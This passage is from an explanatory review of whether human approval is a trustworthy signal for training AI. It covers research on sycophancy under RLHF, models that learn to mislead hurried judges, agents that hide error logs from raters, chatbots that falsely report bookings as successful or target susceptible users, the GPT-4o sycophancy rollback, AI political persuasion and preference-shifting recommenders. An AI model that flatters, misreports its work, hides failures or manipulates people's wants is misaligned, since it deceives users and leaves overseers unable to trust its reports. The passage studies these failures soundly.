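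Critch and Krueger apply Goodhart's law to safety tests. If every test is public, developers can build a system that passes them all without being safe, even if they don't intend to. Critch and Krueger therefore recommend always withholding some criteria for high-stakes systems.

### Persuading someone who knows better

Someone who knows that a system is trying to win their approval can allow for this and demand better evidence. Economists have worked out how much persuasion can influence a person who does this perfectly.

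*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

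Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would convict the 30 guilty defendants out of every 100. The prosecutor's best design does better than that:

1. If the defendant is guilty, the investigation always points to guilt.
2. If the defendant is innocent, it points to guilt 3/7 of the time.
3. Out of 100 defendants, it therefore incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones.
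4. An incriminated defendant is guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, so the judge convicts all 60.

Each conviction carries information even though the judge convicts 60% of defendants and knows that only 30% are guilty. Guilty defendants are always convicted and innocent ones are convicted 3/7 of the time, so by Bayes' rule a conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3, from 3 to 7 up to 1 to 1. An acquittal carries even more information, since nobody the judge acquits is guilty. The prosecutor can't get more convictions by incriminating more innocent people. If the investigation incriminated 40 innocent people per 100 defendants, an incriminated defendant would be guilty only 43% of the time and the judge would stop convicting.

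An approver who rejects by default and reasons correctly has to see real evidence before approving anything. This is a good objection to the idea that persuasion always makes approval uninformative.

But the information doesn't make the judge more accurate. The judge is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, or 70 out of 100, and could have been right just as often by acquitting everyone. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this result to an AI that knows the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions and wants a person to answer "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the AI's best strategy leaves the person no more accurate than they would be without the AI. If the questions are related, the person may become more accurate, but by at most half the gap between their unaided accuracy and perfect accuracy.

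The objection also depends on the judge's low starting belief. Suppose that, instead of defendants, someone is judging answers from a system that is right 70% of the time, and approves anything more likely to be right than wrong. This person approves by default, so the system can get 100% approval by revealing nothing that distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. The system doesn't have to lie, and the approver makes no error of reasoning. If the approver must be 90% sure, the system can at most get approval for all its right answers and about 26% of its wrong ones. For a system that is usually right, then, how much information approval carries depends heavily on how sure people must be before they approve.

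A real AI might also lie, which the Bayesian persuasion model rules out. In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, the economist Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the model could help people learn from persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that developers could simply penalise a system for withholding information, and that the much bigger challenge was getting it to be truthful, which the model doesn't address.

However, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with the same judge, even one where the prosecutor can lie without penalty. This is because a judge who knows that the prosecutor may be lying believes less. Lying does help against people who don't allow for it. Charlie Steiner raises a similar problem in reply to Tadepalli, saying that a real AI might get the judge to do something other than reason by Bayes' rule.

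Approval can become uninformative in two ways. Bad work may look exactly like good work, in which case even a perfect reasoner will approve either everything or nothing. Or the two may differ visibly, but people don't discount enough for the persuasion that obscures the difference.

### Do people discount for persuasion?

People seem to discount what a system tells them much more when someone has told them exactly what the system is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

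Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. The label gave them little new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its purpose.

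The first two groups had some reason to be wary, because the study presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They still moved twice as far as people who had read the instructions. This doesn't show that 6.3 points was the correct amount, since good arguments should change people's minds somewhat and the study didn't measure how much they should. But a perfect reasoner would have allowed for the chatbot's purpose without reading its instructions.

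Shoppers made even less allowance for the AI's influence in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which tested whether AI assistants could steer 2,012 people towards sponsored products. Most participants didn't notice the steering. When they learned about it afterwards, the share who kept the book they had chosen fell by only about 5 percentage points. They may have failed to allow for the AI's influence, but many may also have liked the book.

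### Three ways for approval to go wrong

When people approve of bad work, the cause may be one of three failures, each of which could happen to a loan officer at a bank:

- **The approver cannot see the flaw.** The model recommends a loan on the strength of a forged payslip, and the officer has no way to tell it from a real one.
- **The approver is misled about the flaw.** The payslip has an obvious mistake in it, but the model's explanation calls it "verified", so the officer doesn't look.
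- **The approver has come to want something else.** After a year of instant recommendations, the officer cares more about speed than about whether borrowers can repay, and approves the loan despite knowing about the payslip.

Once told the facts, an officer who couldn't see the forgery or was misled about it will withdraw the approval, but one whose wants have changed will not. To find out whether officers were misled or just couldn't see the forgery, the bank can remove the model's explanations and check whether officers accept fewer of its wrong recommendations. If they do, the explanations were misleading them.

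By this test, the medical students in Wuhan mostly suffered from the first failure, since they missed most of GPT-4o's errors even without explanations.

Systems that model people well could make the second and third failures more common. Critch and Krueger warn that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would reveal what that person needs to see or hear to be convinced of something. They also describe a system that gains people's trust by satisfying their short-term preferences, then exploits that trust in ways they later regret. But people's wants can change without a system scheming to change them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies the political theorist Langdon Winner's term "reverse adaptation" to AI. The term describes people adjusting their goals to fit the means they have.

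Bayes' rule alone can't reveal this third failure, because someone has to decide what counts as a right answer before anyone can calculate the two acceptance rates. The officer's approval looks highly informative if a fast decision on a bad loan counts as a right answer, as it does under the officer's new standard. The same approval may be uninformative under the standard the officer held a year earlier.

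## Does training on approval teach systems to please rather than to be right?

Training on approval teaches a system to please rather than to be right when pleasing answers win more approval than correct ones. Whether they do depends on who gives the approval and what they can check. The best-known experiment on this question has serious flaws, but something like this has happened in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people.

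### How approval becomes a training signal

Companies have trained ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many other chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form it has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, called the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
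3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

In the usual reward model, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), where *r* is an answer's score. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.4 gives it about a 60% chance. Nothing in these steps measures whether an answer is true. Truth raises the score only if it makes people more likely to choose the answer, and a confident tone or an invented statistic can raise it in the same way.

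Training on approval can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) identifies when this happens. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* represents how hard the developers push for high scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

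Suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and that people choose the agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeable answers have the same score, and all corrections have the same score, each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The model agrees with the mistake 27% of the time when *β* is 1, about 65% when it is 5, and 94% when it is 10, so a mild preference among raters can produce a strong tendency in the model. But if people preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same training with a *β* of 5 would reduce agreement from 20% to 3%.

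Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreeable replies above corrections. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and had a language model write 64 replies that gave in and 64 that corrected the user. On average, the corrections scored higher for most prompts, but the agreeable replies scored higher for roughly 30 to 40% of them. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeable replies scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

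### How much do people prefer agreement?

A fair test of sycophancy has to account for whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did this for three large collections of human comparisons. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, was used to rate how strongly each answer validated the user.

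| Source of the comparisons | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers imagining they wrote the request) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (members of the public voting on a website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The researchers call this preference weak and note that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally like being agreed with.

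That seems right as a description of the raters, but even a weak preference may be enough to train a model to please. Excluding ties, people chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections, almost the same rate as in the example above. This preference does no harm if the model learns to agree only when the user is right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that training on a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model to associate agreement in general with reward.

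Who does the rating also matters. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by a margin of 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment favoured the less validating answer by 2.3 points. Arena voters write their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who do so will reward sycophancy more, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. The figures fit this conjecture but don't establish it, because the three groups also had different instructions and saw different conversations, and HH-RLHF had the largest margin overall.

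Ordinary users also differ from paid annotators in how much they reveal to the model. An annotator usually judges an answer to someone else's prompt, and the model has no information about the annotator, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has just told the model what they want and believe, and may have done so for months. Companies get these clicks for free, so they have good reason to train on them.

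### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval and correctness diverge when people have little time to judge. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people evaluate outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers who were native English speakers. They had the passage in front of them but only three minutes to decide, and the average passage was about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in that time. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and a more general one trained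 on Chatbot Arena votes.

In the programming task, the model wrote code to solve a problem, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its benchmark tests, an average of 34.

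| Training reward | Change in approval | Acceptance when wrong | Judges' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed, but judges accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 points for reading with the first reward model and 18.3 points for programming. In the first row, judges did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes on reading both before and after the system's training, and spent slightly longer on programs afterward (558 seconds instead of 540), so they had not become lazier.

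The judges' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which alerted judges to the error. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programming model began to write tangled code that judges couldn't follow, so they relied on the few tests they wrote themselves, which the code often passed. One program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for its problem but every test its judge wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but that model's programs often failed the first test a judge tried.

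Some of this is better writing rather than trickery, since a consistent argument would also make a right answer more convincing. But inconsistency had been one of the few signs of error that a hurried judge could spot, and training removed the inconsistency without correcting the errors.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled judges much less often.

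### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found two problems with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded correct, not correct answers. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of the story. When the critics used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened stories contained enough to determine the answer, it classified about 88% as insufficient.

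If neither the model nor the judge that rewards it can find the answer, the model can improve its score only by arguing more persuasively. The critics say this setup comes close to training a model to mislead on purpose, whereas Wen and colleagues presented it as a standard RLHF pipeline.

They then reran the version that used Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original set-up, the rate expected from guessing between two options. Reward and accuracy now increased together.

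In another run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text does explain why the original model failed to improve. But the critics had also found that accuracy fell somewhat during the original training while the reward rose, and in this run it did not fall, even without the story. Something about the newer model or the prompts must have prevented the decline. The critics did not find out which, and this result does not support their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible.

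They also didn't repeat the human study. A model that is right 70% of the time still gives wrong answers, and nobody knows whether the corrected training would make those more convincing to people. They didn't rerun the other reading experiment or the programming one either. In the programming task, they found that the software cut roughly a third of the prompts short and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect.

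The original researchers replied that they had left out the story deliberately, to imitate real judges who can't check a long article in limited time. They also said that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they had never instructed or directly rewarded a model to deceive anyone. The first point has some force, because people do rate summaries of documents they haven't read. But the judges in the study had the passage and three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Judges' limited time is also no reason to withhold most of the story from the model that has to answer.

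The human measurements still hold after the critique. People accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the programming result largely stands, though it comes from ten judges and the rise in their error rates is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). But the reading task no longer counts as evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It shows only that a model learns to persuade when neither it nor its judge can tell what is true. Results from both sides also show that better-informed rewards lead to more correct answers.

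### Judges who see only part of the work

Developers can supply a missing story, but a person judging an AI agent may never see most of what the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what RLHF would teach in that situation, even if data were unlimited and raters judged sensibly from what they saw.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. If the installation fails, the log shows an error message unless the agent has added a short command that discards it. An empty log could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never attempted the installation. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, they rate the empty log above the one with an error, and the agent learns to hide its errors.

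Lang and colleagues prove that this is one of only two ways for such training to go wrong. Compare the behaviour that is really best with the behaviour that looks best to the raters, and suppose that neither is both. For each, take how good it looks minus how good it is:

- The behaviour that looks best looks better than the other one but is in fact worse, so this difference must be larger for it.
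- The difference equals the average amount by which raters overestimate the system minus the average amount by which they underestimate it.
- So either raters overestimate the system more than before, or they underestimate it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the first result "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". The second result comes at the expense of the work here, although it sounds like an improvement. They compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with a supervisor describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

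Making raters more suspicious can fix the first problem but cause the second. In another example, a successful installation leaves the log empty by default. Raters who suspect that an empty log means the agent did nothing will train it to write long reports they would rather not read.

The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It doesn't cover intentions, so "deceptive" here means only that training favours behaviour that gives raters false beliefs. There would be no gap if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaved, but such raters would have little need to look at the log. A more practical remedy is to make the training software account for what raters can't see. This produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to work out what the raters wanted.

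### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Micah Carroll later co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues. The critics stress that they don't doubt the general danger, particularly where companies train on user ratings.

In the experiments, a language model played users who were asking for emotional support, booking a ticket, weighing up a risky action or discussing politics, and then rated the replies. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on the replies with especially good or bad ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, users tended to give a bad rating when told that a booking had failed, and they couldn't see what the booking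 software had reported. The trained model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

Not everyone rewards bad advice, so in the emotional-support setting the researchers made only some users susceptible. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and in the simulation they rewarded it for encouraging things like drug use. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them this encouragement while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the two groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

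A company that looked at average behaviour would probably miss this. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because those tests don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

Two attempted fixes also had disappointing results. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training material, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

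No real people took part in the experiments. The researchers decided how susceptible users would respond, and they concede that the simulated feedback in one setting was unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how many people would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement. They do show that a chatbot can learn to give such encouragement even if few users reward it, because it can learn to identify those users and treat them differently from everyone else.

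### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

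The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, since they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

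Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions.

The trial was a poor check on this fault because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people in the trial liked flattery as much as the people whose ratings had trained the model, a more flattering model would look better. The testers' doubts, which proved correct, came from a different kind of judgment.

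This is the best evidence that training on approval can cause sycophancy outside the laboratory, but it comes from a single company describing its own mistake. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Afterwards, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

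### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy is still common, though it doesn't seem to be getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. The chatbot in their main experiment, which was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported what the user was already inclined to do.

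Models also become more sycophantic when they know more about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

Users' ratings are a poor way to detect the problem. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to create four assistants: an ordinary one, one told to put accuracy first, and two that flattered the user, one mildly and one strongly. They then measured how accurate each was on factual questions when a simulated user kept pushing for another answer. The ordinary assistant was right 59.6% of the time, the accuracy-first one 81.9%, and the strong flatterer, which was told to agree with the user almost no matter what, 8.7%.

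About 400 people then discussed policy questions or drafted emails with one of the four assistants. They rated the accurate assistant significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They gave the ordinary model and the extreme flatterer similar ratings, even though the ordinary model had been nearly seven times as accurate under pressure. But people weren't rating the factual answers, and they may have disliked the accurate assistant's manner more than its accuracy. Each study also had only about 50 people per assistant, too few to rule out a modest difference between the ordinary model and the flatterer.

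Sycophantic advice doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with an AI. The AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no AI. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected it to push such people further apart. The AI also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer.

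The likely reason is that even slanted advice contained facts and objections that people hadn't considered. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people are used to some flattery from chatbots and allow for it. When the researchers told the AI to be much more sycophantic, it brought people together less, which suggests that people didn't fully allow for the extra flattery. But it still didn't leave them further apart than they were without AI. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

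In both experiments, adding flattery did not increase approval, and in Naveed and Fain's, reducing flattery lowered it. Current models may already flatter users about as much as users prefer. Training on approval would tend to produce that level of flattery, although neither experiment shows that it did.

The results are less reassuring for personal disputes. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Cheng and others in which people discussed a conflict in their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiment compared this AI with one told not to be sycophantic, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no AI. An AI also gets only one side of a dispute, so it may have few facts that would correct the user's view.

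## Can AI systems change what people approve of?

AI systems can change what people approve of, at least for a while. The best evidence concerns political opinions. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, a single conversation with a language model moved people's views on a policy by about 13 points out of 100, although most of that change disappeared within months. Researchers know much less about whether AI systems can make people think better of AI. The main evidence that AI systems can change what people want comes from simulations.

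A loan officer who uses a bank's scoring model could change in all three ways. The officer might come to believe that the model is more accurate than it is, which the bank could correct with a record of the model's errors. The model's written reasons might persuade the officer that banks in general should lend more to self-employed people, which is an opinion about the world. Or the officer's wants might change, as when the officer in the earlier example came to care most about speed. Researchers call this a preference shift. In each case, the officer may approve more of the model's recommendations even though the recommendations haven't improved.

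### Persuading people about politics

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with unusually skilled human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured how much further the other participants' ratings moved than this group's.

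| Human persuaders | Points moved by the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also received about eight hours of coaching, during which they could argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. In the experiments with online workers and debaters, no individual human did better than the AI's average.

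The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

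People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that training a model to persuade, or instructing it to supply plenty of information, increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, possibly because a model that has to produce as many claims as possible runs short of true ones. This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better, since true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion in the 2026 experiments. Some models in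 those experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) seems to contradict these results. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). This is good evidence that older models had no general advantage, but it provides little evidence about current models in conversation. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the 12, people read a single message, so the model could not answer objections or add claims over several turns. The results also varied much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues attribute most of this variation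 to the model, the format and the subject, though 12 results are too few to separate those influences.

The effects fade, however. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

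Persuasion by AI also depends on people discussing the subject with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot to use in everyday life. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

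The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage discussion of the economy, 40% of the first group never encountered the argument. But the estimated effect on people who did encounter it was still only 0.068, perhaps because a few sentences are easy to ignore in a conversation about something else. The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot restrained. A less subtle company might have more influence, but it would also be more likely to be caught.

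### Would ratings of an AI reveal its influence?

The main results are about policies and donations, so they don't show whether an AI can win approval for itself. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, but they didn't know they were rating an AI. A more direct test would have a model argue for its own reliability, then check whether people accept more of its wrong answers.

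Velez and colleagues come closest to measuring approval of the AI, because they also asked people about the chatbot. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or how often they used it. But these people were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. All four differences were between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations and only just statistically significant. If anything, the persuasion slightly lowered approval of the chatbot, and asking only about trust would not have revealed this.

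Ratings were even less informative in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, a study of personalised advice by Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026). They had 240 Americans with some investing experience rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then talked to an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had picked in advance, regardless of the participant's own, and could revise their rankings afterwards. For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income, household and values. It used the same evidence about the companies for everyone. For half of each group, it also matched its manner of speaking to the participant's personality.

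Matching people's manner made no reliable difference. When the AI tied its arguments to people's lives, 59.2% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. People also moved further towards the AI's ranking. Yet the personal arguments had no detectable effect on seven ratings of the AI, which covered the quality and correctness of its advice, its intelligence, its likeability, two kinds of trust, and willingness to use it again. The average quality rating, for instance, was 5.86 out of 7 with personal arguments and 5.92 without. A company that watched only these ratings would not have noticed that its assistant had become much better at steering people.

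People can know that an AI swayed them and think no worse of it. When Rahman and colleagues asked participants how much the AI had influenced them, the average answer was 5.20 out of 7 with personal arguments and 4.46 without. This influence didn't show up in the ratings because none of the seven questions was about influence.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone decided badly, since all three companies were reasonable choices and no one invested real money. The effect also depended on the measure. Participants rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, and personal arguments did not shift these ratings any further towards the company the AI favoured. Personal arguments may have changed people's choices only when they already saw the options as close. With 240 participants, the study could also have missed small changes in the ratings. Likeability was a little lower with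 personal arguments, at 4.00 out of 5 compared with 4.19.

### Making people easier to satisfy

A system can also raise its approval by changing people's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. Suppose a video service shows a viewer ten suggestions per session. With her present, varied tastes she clicks on five, but a devoted fan of one kind of video would click on nine. Turning her into such a fan takes 20 sessions, during which she clicks on only three suggestions per session. The service loses 40 clicks in that time, then gains four per session and makes up the loss in ten more sessions. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over 20 sessions would get more clicks by leaving her tastes alone. One trained to maximise clicks over 100 sessions would gain 280 by changing them.

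Training a recommender strengthens whatever patterns of suggestions lead to more clicks in the long run, which may include patterns that change the viewer's tastes. This can happen even if the recommender has no concept of taste.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether recommenders change what users want. They used simulated users because nobody can directly observe what a real person wants. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them. They then trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement.

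A third recommender also aimed at long-term engagement, but its training penalised it for changing users in suspicious ways. It had to choose items that would suit users' current wants, their original wants, and the wants they would have developed from random suggestions, with equal weight on each. Random suggestions were a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The table shows how well each system's choices suited these three sets of wants.

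| Recommender | Wants at the time | Original wants | Wants after random suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best in the first column, the only one a company tracking engagement would see. It did worst by the other two standards because it had driven users towards a narrow set of tastes that they didn't start with and wouldn't have developed from random suggestions. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but many companies would be reluctant to accept it.

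A real company would have to use its users' past choices to estimate what they want. When the researchers did this, their estimates still ranked the long-term recommenders with and without the penalty in the right order. But the estimates overrated the harmful one, scoring it 1.28 by users' original wants when its true score was −0.08.

The field evidence for this kind of manipulation is weak. Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that changing users would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real people are more complicated. They cite experiments in which recommendations affected real people's preferences, and note that companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that optimize for long-term engagement. So both the influence and the incentive exist, but Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.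 To find out, a company could randomly assign users to recommenders trained over shorter and longer periods, then measure what those users want when they are away from the service.

Training recommenders only on immediate clicks would not solve the problem, because the immediate recommender in the simulation also shifted users' tastes, though less strongly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the service less later. A system that ignores later effects has no reason to avoid clickbait, and they report that YouTube began considering longer-term effects partly for this reason.

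### Which wants should count?

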